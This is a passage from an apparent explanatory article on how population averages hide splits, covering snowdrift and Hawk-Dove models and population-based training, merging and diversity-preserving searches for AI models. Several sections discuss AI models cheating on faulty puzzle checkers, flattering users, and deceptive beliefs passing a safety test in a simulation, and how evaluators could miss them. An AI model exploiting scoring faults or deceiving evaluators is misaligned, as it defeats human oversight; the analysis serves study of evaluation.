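These are equal at p = 1.64/2.8, or about 0.586. Each group has an advantage when it is rare, so the population settles at 58.6% full investors and 41.4% non-investors.

Mean investment has moved from 0.60 to 0.586. Before the split that average described everyone, and afterwards nobody's investment is within 0.4 of it.

### Why the mean hardly moves

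The near-constancy of the mean is no accident of the end state. If we expand the payoff of a player who invests y in a population with mean investment m, the part that depends on y is

0.2y² + (1.44 − 2.8m)y.

The other players affect the choice of y only through their mean, m. Investing becomes less worthwhile for everyone as m rises and more worthwhile as m falls. The feedback that lets the two groups coexist therefore also keeps the mean steady, but it does not limit the spread around it.

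Two groups that invest x₁ and x₂ earn the same when

m = [1.44 + 0.2(x₁ + x₂)]/2.8.

For example, when the groups have reached 0.4 and 0.8, the mean is still exactly 0.60. If they move apart at equal speed, the mean stays there until the upper group reaches 1 and the lower one reaches 0.2. It then falls to 0.586 as the lower group moves from 0.2 to 0. Even if the groups moved at very different speeds, the mean would stay between 0.557 and 0.629, as long as their shares had time to adjust.

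Mean payoff is another matter. It falls from 3.024 to 2.694, or by about 11%, because payoff is a curved function of investment and its average depends on the spread as well as the mean. In this game,

mean payoff = payoff in a uniform population with the same mean − 1.2V,

where V is the variance of investment. A uniform population investing 0.586 would earn 2.986. The variance after the split is 0.243, which takes off another 0.291. Nearly all of the fall therefore comes from the spread, and very little from the slightly lower mean.

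An evaluator who recorded only payoffs would notice the fall but could not tell what caused it, since a uniform population investing about 0.49 would also earn 2.694. An evaluator who also recorded the average investment and knew the payoff formula could work out the cause. A mean investment of 0.586 with a mean payoff of 2.694 implies a variance of 0.243, the largest possible for investments between 0 and 1 with that mean, and this occurs only if everyone invests either everything or nothing.

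### Changing the cost

Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, derive a general formula for the difference between the mean before the split and the mean after it. With b₂, b₁ and c₂ as above, it reduces to

fall in mean investment = (4.8 − c₁)/16.8.

Changing c₁ alone gives these results:

| c₁ | Investment before the split | Non-investors after the split | Mean investment after the split | Mean payoff before | Mean payoff after |
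|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.68 | 0.967 | 10.0% | 0.900 | 4.305 | 4.140 |
| 4.56 | 0.600 | 41.4% | 0.586 | 3.024 | 2.694 |
| 4.80 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.500 | 2.600 | 2.300 |
| 5.92 | 0.033 | 90.0% | 0.100 | 0.198 | 0.460 |

At c₁ = 4.8, mean investment does not change at all as the population splits. Sasaki and Okada simulated this case with 10,000 players who sometimes copied the investment of a player with a higher payoff, with occasional small mutations. The population started with no investment, gathered at an intermediate level and then split towards the two extremes.

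At c₁ = 3.68, the split leaves a much smaller minority of non-investors than at c₁ = 4.56, but it is easier to notice. Mean investment falls by 7% rather than 2%. The change looks larger still when measured as the shortfall from full investment, which triples from 0.033 to 0.10 at c₁ = 3.68 but rises only from 0.40 to 0.414 at c₁ = 4.56. When nearly everyone in a population behaves well, there is little existing misconduct to mask a new minority. But an evaluator would notice the change only if they had also measured the population before the split.

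Whether payoff gives a better warning than investment depends on c₁. Payoff falls proportionally more than investment at c₁ = 4.56, but less at c₁ = 3.68. In *Evolution of cooperation and costly incentives in the continuous snowdrift game*, Sasaki (2016) writes that branching has a negligible effect on average cooperation but lowers the average payoff. That is true at c₁ = 4.8, the value he uses, but not at every value of c₁. Above about 5.55, mean payoff rises after the split, because the uniform population was investing so little that a minority of full investors more than makes up for the loss from the wider spread. An evaluator tracking payoff at c₁ = 5.92 would see it more than double.

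The reverse process, in which two groups merge, can also leave the mean unchanged. If x* attracts the population and is a fitness maximum, a mixture of full investors and non-investors is unstable once intermediate investments become possible. Sasaki and Okada show that the two groups then evolve towards each other and merge, and that this happens over a wider range of parameters than lasting coexistence does. In their simulated example, a half-and-half mixture becomes a single group investing 0.5. Mean investment is 0.5 before and after the merger, but mean payoff, calculated from the formulas, rises from 2.65 to 3.25.

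A split can have later effects that the average does reveal. Sasaki gave players a second trait, the amount they donate to a fund that rewards investors in proportion to what they invest. Donating was not advantageous in a uniform population, so donations evolved to zero while investment settled at 0.5. The population then split, and the upper group began donating again only after it had moved well away from the lower one. The upper group ended up investing and donating the maximum, while the lower group invested 0.29 and donated nothing. If the two groups' payoffs are equal, the upper group makes up about 58% of the population and mean investment is about 0.70. Averages taken soon after the split would have shown little sign of this later change.

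### Players who meet only their neighbours

In the models described so far, any two players are equally likely to meet. Hauert and Doebeli (2021), in *Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity*, examined what happens when players interact only with their neighbours. Their equations predict that spatial structure suppresses branching if mutations are very small. But their simulations also produced splits that the equations could not predict. Hauert and Doebeli conclude that, overall, spatial structure tends to promote diversity, especially when selection is strong.

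Hauert's *Interactive simulations complementing Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity* gives the settings for a comparison between a well-mixed population of 10,000 and a 100 × 100 grid on which each player had four neighbours. Under weak to moderate selection, the simulations largely agreed with the equations, and the range of costs and benefits that led to branching was markedly smaller on the grid. Under strong selection, populations on the grid diversified over a much wider range.

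The new splits depend on large mutations. On the grid, a resident population may resist mutants that differ slightly from it but not mutants that invest far more or far less. Mutants with trait values in between lose to the residents, and stronger selection narrows this gap. One large mutation, or a run of small ones in the same direction, can cross it.

Hauert tested this explanation in four strong-selection settings by reducing the typical mutation size from 0.01 to 0.0001 and running the simulations ten times as long. In two settings, the population no longer split. In a third, the whole population moved to one side or the other, depending on where it started. In the fourth, it still split, but much more slowly.

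Strong selection on a grid can divide even a population playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which the benefits of an investment go only to the other player. In a well-mixed population, investment in this game falls almost to zero. On the grid, with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.3, investment also disappeared under moderate selection, but high and low investors coexisted under strong selection. The large standard deviation around the mean in the published graph suggested two types, and snapshots of the grid confirmed that both were present.

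### Agents that learn instead of reproducing

Individuals can also become more extreme around a steady average without selection. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 200,000 agents that played simple games against random partners and adjusted their own strategies after every round. No agent left descendants or was removed for a low score, so the changes came from agents learning in response to one another.

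One of the games was Hawk-Dove, whose payoffs have the same ranking as those of the classic snowdrift game. Two Doves share food and get 1 each. A Hawk takes everything from a Dove, so the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove 0. Two Hawks fight and each gets a negative payoff, f. If Hawks make up a share h of the actions an agent meets, playing Hawk earns fh + 2(1 − h) and playing Dove earns 1 − h. The two are equal at

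h = 1/(1 − f).

With f = −2, the value used in the longest runs, agents do equally well playing Hawk or Dove if their partners play Hawk one third of the time. This is called the mixed equilibrium. A population can reach it if every agent plays Hawk with probability one third, or if a third of the agents always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove.

Each agent's policy was a probability of playing Hawk, and these probabilities started out scattered around 50%. Each population used one of two learning rules. Under policy gradient, an agent shifts its policy towards whichever action would have earned more against its latest partner. Under learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), the agent also takes into account how its partner is about to learn.

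The published plots show that under both rules, most agents became nearly pure Hawks or Doves while the population average settled at the mixed equilibrium. LOLA agents moved towards pure strategies faster in the early steps, although their average took longer to settle. The separation was slow in both populations, and after 10,000 steps it was still unclear whether every agent would become pure. When Bouteiller and colleagues mixed the two kinds of learner equally, each kind made up half of the final Hawks and half of the final Doves, so the learning rule did not determine which group an agent joined.

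Single agents trained by self-play did not become pure Hawks or pure Doves, so their results would not have predicted the population's split. A policy-gradient agent converged to the mixed equilibrium, and a LOLA agent converged to playing Hawk 70% of the time, which gives a lower payoff.

The cause also differs from that in the continuous snowdrift game, where intermediate investors earn less than the extremes. Intermediate agents in Hawk-Dove face no such penalty that could drive them to the extremes. An agent that mixes its actions earns the average of what the two actions earn, weighted by how often it plays each. At equilibrium both actions earn the same, so every mixture does too. Sasaki and Okada make the same point about models that treat partial cooperation as a probability of cooperating, where the fitness curve is flat at equilibrium and rare types can drift in.

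The learning rule itself offers a likelier explanation. With f = −2, a policy-gradient agent that plays Hawk with probability p and meets a partner that plays Hawk with probability q changes its preference for Hawk in proportion to

p(1 − p)(1 − 3q).

A partner that plays Hawk more than a third of the time pushes the agent towards Dove, and any other partner pushes it towards Hawk, so random meetings move it back and forth. But the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an agent at 50% and about 0.01 for one at 99%, so an agent that gets close to a pure strategy almost stops learning and tends to stay there. Bouteiller and colleagues give this explanation for policy-gradient agents in Rock-Paper-Scissors. It probably also applies to the Hawk-Dove agents, which represent their policies in the same way.

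Random pairing explains why the average ends up at the equilibrium. Bouteiller and colleagues point out that if each agent always played the same partner, every pair would end up with one Hawk and one Dove, so the average would be 50% Hawk whatever the penalty for fighting. With random pairing and f = −2, it is one third.

Not every game divides the population. In Stag Hunt, two agents earn most by hunting a stag together, but an agent that tries it alone gets nothing and would have done better to hunt a hare. All the policy-gradient agents ended up hunting hares and all the LOLA agents stags, so each agent behaved much like the average of its population.

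In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the learning rule determined whether the population split. The policy-gradient agents formed three groups of about equal size, one for each action, and nearly every agent always played its group's action. The LOLA agents all learned to play each action a third of the time. For the first few thousand steps after the groups formed, the two populations had nearly the same average policy. Recording one action from each agent would not have distinguished them either, because picking a random agent and then one of its actions is the same as drawing from the average policy. Telling them apart would have required observing the same agent repeatedly. After about 4,000 steps, the policy-gradient groups became unequal by chance, and some agents began switching to whatever beat the largest group, which set off a cycle.

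## What population-based training does to differences between models

Population-based training makes models more alike on the trait it scores, because it keeps replacing weak models with copies of strong ones. Each copy also inherits the strong model's other traits, including habits that the score does not measure. A bad habit will therefore probably end up in every model or in none, rather than in a minority.

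### Copying strong models over weak ones

When Jaderberg and colleagues used PBT for Atari games, each model trained separately for a set number of steps, and the program then scored it by its average reward in recent games. A model in the bottom 20% of the population copied the weights and hyperparameters of a model drawn at random from the top 20%, and the program multiplied each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random. The other 80% of models carried on unchanged, and the cycle repeated. The copying rule for translation models was stricter. Each model compared its recent scores with those of another model chosen at random, and copied that model only if its average was higher by a statistically significant margin. These models could copy every 2,000 steps in a run of 400,000, so each had up to 200 opportunities.

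A small example in the same paper shows what copying does to two models that would otherwise end up far apart. The aim is to maximise

Q = 1.2 − (x² + y²),

which is highest when x and y are both zero. Two models start at x = y = 0.9. The first has a training setting that changes only x, and the second has one that changes only y. If they train separately, the first ends near (0, 0.9) and the second near (0.9, 0), and both score about 0.4. Under PBT, the weaker model copies the stronger one's position every four steps and slightly alters its own direction of training. The models then reach the maximum, because a single line of descent can improve x for a while and y later. Separate training leaves two opposite specialists with equal scores, while copying brings both models to the same place.

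Jaderberg and colleagues also drew family trees for two of their experiments, one on image generation and one on an Atari game. In each, all the final models descended from a single initial model. They point out that this has to happen eventually, because each copy has only one source. The number of initial models with surviving descendants can fall but never rise. But it can take a long time, and in both experiments several large families coexisted for much of the training.

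How quickly variety disappears depends partly on how often models copy each other. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems that frequent copying can cause. In "diversity collapse", repeated cloning of the top models leaves a population of near-duplicates. In "hyperparameter collapse", selection favours settings that bring immediate gains. For example, lowering a model's learning rate often improves its score immediately, so models with low learning rates replace those that might have found a better solution later. Less frequent copying slows both processes but lets poor models train for longer. Doulazmi and colleagues propose dividing the population into groups that copy at different intervals and occasionally exchange members.

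Their experiments on simulated robots also showed that PBT can greatly improve performance with the hyperparameters held fixed. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on luck, and copying spreads the results of the luckiest runs, along with whatever else the models in those runs happened to learn.

### Eight language models on the same tasks

PBT has a long record in game playing, but developers have rarely used it to train language models. In one of the first systematic studies of this use, Xu and colleagues compared eight learners that could copy each other with eight that trained independently, giving both groups the same computing power. All sixteen started from the same base model and received rewards for answers that an automatic checker accepted.

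Their copying rule is stricter than the original one. After each validation test, a member compares its score with the most recent scores its peers had reached after the same amount of computing time. The top three of the eight continue unchanged. For the bottom two, the outcome depends on how far they trail the best score, b, and on the standard deviation of all the scores, s:

- If the gap is larger than both s and 0.05b, the member copies a stronger model.
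- If the gap is smaller than that but larger than both 0.1s and 0.02b, the member keeps its weights and only its hyperparameters change.
- If the gap is smaller still, nothing changes.

Suppose the best member scores 80% and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points. A bottom-two member at 75% copies a stronger model, one at 77% gets new settings, and one at 79% carries on. The member at 75% can copy any of the current top three, or one of up to ten earlier checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that did at least as well as the current best.

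These margins guard against considerable noise in the scores. In the experiments on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, the validation set has 229 puzzles and each model attempts every puzzle twice. If the attempts are independent, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2 points. A stricter cut-off would often replace unlucky models instead of worse ones. But with these margins, a habit that lowers a model's accuracy by a single point would not, on its own, get the model replaced or even retuned.

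Xu and colleagues ran the Enigmata experiment from a carefully tuned starting configuration and from a poor one, with a higher learning rate and other settings that made training less stable. They also tested a version in which members copied each other but kept their hyperparameters fixed. The table shows accuracy on separate test puzzles, averaged over the last fifth of training.

| Start | Method | Average of eight members | Best on validation | Worst on validation | Gap |
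|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Independent | 75.40% | 78.00% | 73.03% | 4.97 points |
| Tuned | Copying only | 77.73% | 77.76% | 77.54% | 0.22 points |
| Tuned | Copying and new settings | 77.59% | 78.12% | 77.03% | 1.09 points |
| Poor | Independent | 40.87% | 45.86% | 26.70% | 19.16 points |
| Poor | Copying only | 70.07% | 70.47% | 69.68% | 0.79 points |
| Poor | Copying and new settings | 76.40% | 76.74% | 75.79% | 0.95 points |

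From the poor start, the independent learners improved at first and then deteriorated, some much further than others. Copying alone cut the gap between the best-ranked and worst-ranked members from 19 points to less than 1. Changing the settings as well raised the average by another 6 points without reopening the gap. (The ranking comes from the validation puzzles, so the two members named in each row need not be the most extreme on the test.)

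The same narrowing appeared on Nemotron, a mixture of mathematics, programming and other tasks, with a larger base model. The standard deviation between members was 3.4 points for independent learners and 0.6 for the PBT population. The average of a PBT population therefore describes its members well on the scored trait. Separate populations can also resemble each other. Two Nemotron populations trained with different random seeds averaged 60.57% and 59.76%.

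The members' settings remained more varied than their scores. At the end of the run from the poor start, six members were using one loss function (RLOO) and two were using another (GSPO). A loss function determines how right and wrong answers change a model's weights. Both loss functions could have persisted without selection maintaining them. Whenever the program altered a member's loss function, it switched the member to the other one, so random changes kept reintroducing whichever was scarce. Members using RLOO also stored and passed on GSPO's limits on the size of each update, which had no effect because RLOO does not use them.

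The Enigmata puzzles also show how a scoring error could spread a bad habit. A fault in the original collection had made 3,070 of 6,024 sliding-tile boards unsolvable, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the marks for that puzzle type. In two number puzzles, the checkers accepted arithmetic operations that the rules forbade. Xu and colleagues repaired these faults before running their experiments. If the faults had remained, a model that found one of the shortcuts would have scored higher, and its peers would have been more likely to copy it. Selection would then have raised the average rate of cheating across the whole population.

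### A theory for very large populations

Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, provide a mathematical account of how PBT changes the whole distribution of hyperparameters. In their version, every member is equally likely to lose its place, including the best one. The probability that member i supplies the replacement is

exp(Fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ),

where F is a member's fitness score. A member that scores 1 higher than another is therefore e, or about 2.7, times as likely to become the source of a copy. Multiplying all the scores by a constant makes selection stronger or weaker.

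They then take two limits. The population becomes infinitely large, which removes chance, and training becomes very fast compared with copying, so each model's weights settle into a stable random pattern before the next round. The fitness of a hyperparameter setting h becomes an average over the weights that training with h tends to produce, which they call the effective fitness, F̄(h). If selection is weak and the random changes to settings are small, the density ρ of members with setting h follows the selection–mutation equation

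∂ρ/∂t = ρ(F̄ − ⟨F̄⟩) + (σ²/2)Δρ.

Here ⟨F̄⟩ is the population's average fitness, σ is the typical size of the random changes, and Δ is the sum of second derivatives. The first term makes settings more common if their fitness is above average and less common if it is below. The second term spreads members out around their current settings. Biologists use equations of the same form for selection and mutation.

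F̄ depends only on a member's own settings, so a type gains no advantage from being rare. The fitter of two groups therefore takes over, as it does when fitness peaks are fixed.

Borghi and colleagues prove that the population's mean setting, m, approaches the best setting, h*, under three main conditions: there is only one best setting, the initial population has members around it, and selection is strong enough. For any chosen tolerance,

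|m(t) − h*|² ≤ e⁻ᵗ |m(0) − h*|² + (1 − e⁻ᵗ) × tolerance/2.

The initial squared error therefore shrinks by about 63% per unit of time, leaving a remainder that stronger selection can make as small as desired. The theorem is about the mean, so it does not by itself rule out two clusters on either side of h*. Borghi and colleagues expect a single cluster around the best setting in this case, and they found one in two of their experiments. In the first, the settings formed a bell-shaped distribution around the optimum. In the second, 500 neural networks learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, and after 30 rounds of copying the high-performing settings were concentrated in one region.

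The case that matters most for a split is when several settings are equally good. The paper says the population might then settle into a "multimodal" steady state, with several lasting clusters, but leaves the analysis of when this would happen to later work. It does report one simulation on a standard test function with four equally good solutions. All 100,000 members started in a small square near the centre. Ordinary training first took members towards nearby solutions, then copying moved some of them from one solution to another, and the population ended up concentrated around a single solution.

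One simulation is not enough to settle this, especially since its starting point may have favoured one solution. In a population of eight models, chance can eliminate one of two clusters even if both have exactly the same growth rate. If a cluster happens to lose a member in one round, nothing tends to restore its previous size, and a run of such losses eliminates it. In an infinitely large population, both clusters could keep their shares forever.

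### Traits outside the score

Chance has the same effect on any trait that the score does not measure. Suppose one of eight models flatters its users, and the program scores only puzzle solving. A model that copies the flatterer's weights will also flatter users. If copying continues until all eight models descend from one founder, either all of them will flatter users or none will.

If the habit is unrelated to puzzle-solving ability, each initial model is equally likely to be the common ancestor. The whole population therefore ends up with the habit with probability 1/8 and loses it with probability 7/8. If k of N initial models have the habit, it spreads to the whole population with probability k/N.

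A developer who trained 800 such populations, each starting with one model that flatters users and seven that don't, could expect about 100 to end with every model flattering users and 700 with none doing so. The overall rate is 12.5% both before and after training, but the differences that were within each population are now all between populations. An evaluator who tested eight members of one trained population would get eight matching results and might take them as strong evidence about the training method, but they amount to one observation because the models share an ancestor.

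As a rough estimate, if each replacement copies one randomly chosen member over another, N founding families shrink to one after an average of (N − 1)² replacements. For a population of eight, that is 49. Xu and colleagues recorded 82 replacements in an eight-member Enigmata run. Selection can shorten the process by repeatedly copying the same few strong models. Xu and colleagues also used old checkpoints, which can lengthen it because a saved model can bring back a family that had died out.

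Traits that slightly affect the score are also subject to chance in a small population. Let r be the ratio between the copying rate of a model with the trait and that of a model without it. In the Moran model, a standard model of evolution in which each step replaces one member with a copy of another, a trait that starts in one of N members takes over with probability

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ).

With eight members, a 10% advantage raises this probability from 12.5% to 17%, and a 10% disadvantage lowers it only to 8.4%. In a population of 80, the largest that Jaderberg and colleagues used, the same disadvantage reduces it to about 1 in 41,000. A small population is therefore much more likely to end up with a habit that makes its members slightly worse at their tasks.

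An unscored trait can also spread because a model that has it scores well for other reasons. If the model that flatters users is also the best puzzle solver, selection for puzzle solving spreads flattery too. Biologists call this hitchhiking. The 1/8 chance that the habit takes over applies before anyone knows which model is ahead. Once the flattering model has a clear lead, the chance is much higher.

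An early member can strongly influence a population without being exceptional. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) traces ancestry in an evolutionary search that modifies AI agents and tests them on programming tasks. In two of three runs, one agent from the first generation was the parent of almost every later agent. The parents of the search's largest improvements had scored below the median of the population at the time. Any habit in such a parent's code that the tests didn't score would have had many chances to pass to its descendants.

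The calculation for flattery assumes that copies keep behaving like the original, but in PBT they do so only for a while. After copying, a model continues to train on its own random sequence of examples, often with altered settings, and may lose the habit or develop a new one. A model that acquires a bad habit shortly before training ends could therefore be the only one with it, because the others have had no time to copy that model. Xu and colleagues' learners were language models that all began as the same base model, so they shared any habit that model already had. In that case, the argument about founders applies only to habits that appear during the run.

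### True value behind a constant test score

Behaviour that a score doesn't measure can matter far more than the score itself. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this problem with artificial "models", each a collection of abstract beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which is its effect on a safety test, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. Both are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them, ρ, controls how well the signal reflects the true value. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive but its true value is negative.

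Each test question activates a random subset of beliefs, and a model's test score F is the average signal of the beliefs that its questions activate. Models then reproduce in proportion to exp(βF), where β is the strength of selection. In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies of one parent. Eicher ran this version 50 times for each value of ρ.

The final average test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 for all values of ρ, so it gave almost no indication of whether selection had helped. Average true value rose from −0.028 when the signal was unrelated to value (ρ = 0) to 0.398 when the two matched perfectly (ρ = 1), while the share of deceptive beliefs fell from 34.7% to zero. At ρ = 0, a quarter of beliefs were deceptive before selection began, so selecting on the test made them more common.

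Most of this result follows from simple arithmetic. When signals and true values have the same spread, the expected true value of a belief is ρ times its signal. Selection that raises the average signal to 0.4 should therefore raise the average true value to about 0.4ρ, which is 0 when ρ is 0 and 0.4 when ρ is 1. Changing ρ does not change the distribution of signals, so the test score should not vary much. The simulation clearly illustrates what selection on an imperfect test can do, but it is not independent evidence that AI training works this way.

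The results for ρ = 0 also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation in true value of 0.120, compared with 0.057 for ρ = 1. Some of the ρ = 0 populations settled on beliefs that were beneficial on balance and others on harmful ones, as one would expect when a trait doesn't affect the score and spreads or disappears by chance.

In one of Eicher's later, more elaborate versions, beliefs come from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 31.8% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The increase was not quite threefold, because the benign and neutral clusters overlap the deceptive region, which put the starting share of deceptive beliefs above 10%. Another version lets offspring swap some inherited beliefs for new ones at random. Under strong selection (β = 15), these mutations raised the final test score from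 0.698 to 0.962. With mutation, the average true value fell from −0.058 to −0.083 as β rose from 1 to 15.

Improving the test by raising the correlation between signal and value during a run lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points compared with an unchanged test, but it also lowered the test score. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced true value when Eicher tried it alone. Only a combination of mutation, updated questions and a rising correlation lowered the deceptive share (by 8.7 points) and raised true value (by 0.122) without a significant change in the test score.

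These simulations are a reasonable guide to the direction of the effects, as long as their main assumption holds and the test tracks value imperfectly. They are a less reliable guide to the size of the effects, because nobody knows the value of ρ for a real safety evaluation, and it probably differs from one kind of misbehaviour to another. Eicher lists several simplifications, including that beliefs act independently, their effects are additive, and all evaluators are alike. The simulated models also learn nothing between rounds of selection, whereas in PBT most of what a model knows comes from training between rounds of copying. The published averages describe whole populations, so they do not show whether a population ever divides into a deceptive group and an honest one.

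### Merging as recombination

So far, each new model has inherited its weights from a single parent. Model merging, the nearest counterpart to interbreeding, usually averages the weights of two or more parents. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) develops the comparison in detail and tests parts of it on neural networks.

Averaging models' weights resembles blending inheritance, the idea that offspring are intermediate between their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that a rare, useful variant would lose half its strength at every cross and soon disappear. This objection fails for genes because offspring inherit them whole or not at all, but the weights of AI models can blend. If one of eight models has a particular change to its weights and a developer averages all eight, the merged model has that change at one eighth of its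 original size.

If only one model has a habit, copying eventually spreads it to every model or eliminates it. Merging instead averages the models' weights, which produces a model with a smaller version of the weight change behind the habit. That model's behaviour is hard to predict because a network's behaviour is not proportional to its weights. The habit could disappear completely or still appear under some conditions.

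Merging can also combine abilities that arose in different lineages. Gilestro trained three copies of a small language model, one on list puzzles, one on string puzzles and one on arithmetic, and then merged them. Averaged over five repetitions, the merged model answered 65% of questions correctly across the three subjects, compared with 59% for the best specialist. With copying alone, the specialists' lineages would have competed until only one remained.

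Merging worked badly when the parents had learned opposite answers to the same questions. Gilestro taught pairs of language models contradictory conventions for ambiguous requests, such as sorting a list without saying in which direction. When the conventions conflicted fully, the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 on these requests in three repetitions, while each parent scored 0.23 to 0.25 under its own convention. Parents trained on unrelated skills merged without harm, even after twelve times as much training. Across 39 pairs of models, merging tended to do more damage when the parents disagreed more often on the same questions (a rank correlation of 0.45). The damage had no detectable association with the distance between the parents' weights.

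If a population contained two groups with opposite conventions, merging models across the groups would produce poor intermediates. This would select against intermediates, but it would not preserve both groups. Suppose that 80% of models belong to one group, that partners meet at random and that every mixed merge fails. Members of the majority find a compatible partner 80% of the time, and members of the minority only 20%. The minority therefore leaves fewer working offspring per model and shrinks further, whereas an advantage for rare types would keep both groups in the population. Both could also persist if the developer merged only similar models, because the groups would then be separate breeding populations.

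Gilestro also followed three lineages of language models for six generations. Each lineage learned one new skill per generation, and no lineage replaced another. Lineages that merged with another lineage every generation did as well as the others at first, but their average accuracy later collapsed from 0.65 to 0.27. Those that never merged reached 0.796. Lineages that could reject a merge if it scored below the unmerged parent did almost as well, at 0.792, and by the last generation they were rejecting every merge. Gilestro first suspected that conflicting conventions caused the collapse, but moving the conflicting skills to earlier or later generations did not shift its timing correspondingly. Merging with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier did less harm, with a final accuracy of 0.66. Using constant merging to stop a population from dividing would therefore greatly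 reduce its accuracy.

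## Evolutionary searches that keep different kinds of model

Population-based training (PBT) tends to end with one family of similar models. Designers of evolutionary searches often want to avoid this, because a population that has settled on one approach has few alternatives if that approach stops improving. They use several methods to keep the best type from replacing the others. Some make a type less successful as it becomes more common, an effect that a lasting split needs and PBT lacks. Others reserve places for different types, so that rare ones survive even without an advantage.

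### Sharing reward among similar members

Reward sharing, also called fitness sharing, dates from the 1980s. The search divides each member's score by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

shared score of member i = fᵢ / Σⱼ s(dᵢⱼ).

Here fᵢ is member i's ordinary score and dᵢⱼ is its distance from member j on the traits the designer chooses to compare. The function s equals 1 for identical members and falls to 0 at a chosen distance σ, for example linearly, with s(d) = 1 − d/σ. The sum includes the member itself, so a member with no others within distance σ keeps its full score.

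Suppose honest coding agents score 0.9 on a benchmark, agents that cheat clumsily score 0.3, and the two types are further apart than σ. The honest agents would take over without sharing, but with it a population of twelve settles at nine honest agents and three cheats, where every agent has a shared score of 0.1 (0.9/9 and 0.3/3). If the number of cheats fell to two, each would have a shared score of 0.15 and leave more copies than an honest agent. This negative frequency dependence can preserve a type that does much worse on the benchmark.

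Sharing can also break up a population that has gathered at a single best trait value. Suppose the score is 1 − z², σ is 0.5, and nearly the whole population is at z = 0. A rare mutant at z = 0.1 scores only 0.99 but faces 80% as much crowding, so its shared score is about 24% higher than that of the residents. The population then spreads out over the trait values that score well. Two distinct groups are likely only if the score itself has two peaks.

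Whether the search keeps different kinds of agent depends largely on how it measures the distance between them. If it compares agents only by program length, honest agents and cheats with equally long programs count as the same type. They share one reward, and whichever scores higher takes over.

### One champion for each kind of behaviour

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of good solutions that behave differently, instead of a single best one. Its standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer first picks a few measurable features of behaviour, such as how long a coding agent runs and how many files it edits, and divides their ranges into a grid of cells. The search then works as follows:

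1. Create some random members, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
2. Choose an occupied cell at random and copy its member with a random change.
3. Test the new member for both its score and its behaviour.
4. If the matching cell is empty, store the new member there. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever of the two members scores higher.
5. Return to step 2.

MAP-Elites keeps only the best member found so far in each cell, so a 10 × 10 grid can hold up to 100 members, each with a different kind of behaviour. A new member can enter an occupied cell only by replacing the current one, so no kind can increase its share by multiplying. This protects rare kinds more rigidly than reward sharing does. But it protects the middle of the range just as much as the ends, so it usually produces a broad spread of types. It would produce two groups only if the designer defined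 only two cells or if members could not reach the cells in between.

The protection also covers only the features in the grid. Descendants of one strong member can move into neighbouring cells and eventually fill the whole archive. The members would then differ in running time and number of edits, yet all could have inherited the same tendency to deceive users. A designer could make the rate of deception one of the grid's dimensions, but the archive would then contain agents at every level of deception by design, so the deceptive ones would already be known.

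### Rewarding novelty

Novelty search in its original form ignores the task and rewards members for behaving unlike the others. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, used a later version that combines novelty with performance. For each member, the algorithm considers only the others that perform at least as well, and finds the three whose behaviour is most similar. It then ranks the member by its average distance from those three:

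dᵢ = (1/3) Σⱼ ‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖,

where bᵢ is a list of six numbers summarising what member i encountered during a test. The top performers always come first. Below them, a weak member at distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 from its nearest rivals outranks a stronger one at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

Novelty reward depends on how far a member's behaviour is from that of others, so each extra copy of a successful behaviour lowers the reward for members that behave similarly. This negative frequency dependence pushes members away from any common behaviour, including an extreme one, and therefore favours many types or a continuous spread rather than two groups.

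Nisioti and colleagues evolved small neural networks to solve simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or driving an underpowered car up a hill, and changed the problem every 200 generations. They presented every member of a population with the same 512 situations and counted how often each pair chose different actions. Pairs disagreed in 25% to 44% of the situations when the search rewarded novelty, compared with 8% to 23% under a genetic algorithm that simply kept the best performers.

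The size of the difference depends on the problem. In a second comparison in the same paper, novelty reward made no difference to disagreement on pole balancing. On two other problems, disagreement was 0.33 to 0.45 with novelty reward and 0.14 to 0.39 without it. PBT populations were usually the most uniform, with disagreement of 0.01 to 0.12 on those two problems. The exception was DeepSea, an exploration puzzle, where PBT members disagreed more (0.42) than members under novelty reward (0.25).

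These figures are averages over pairs, so they do not show whether the members form groups. A value of 0.25 could mean that every pair disagrees in a quarter of the situations, or that there are two equal groups whose members always agree with each other but disagree with the other group half the time.

Networks in a population can also differ without any reward for novelty. In the car problem, every network that fails to reach the goal gets the same minimum score, so selection doesn't favour one over another. Nisioti and colleagues think this is why the networks in the genetic algorithm's population sometimes became more different from each other on this problem.

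To allow a fair comparison with single models, each population was scored by its centroid, a network whose weights are the average of all the members' weights. Under novelty reward, this score was often misleading because the members had found different solutions and the averaged network carried out none of them. On DeepSea, the best member found the new solution after 57% of the changes, compared with 11% without novelty reward, but the centroid did not improve as much. An evaluator who tested only an averaged model might see behaviour unlike that of any member of the population.

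### Training against a league

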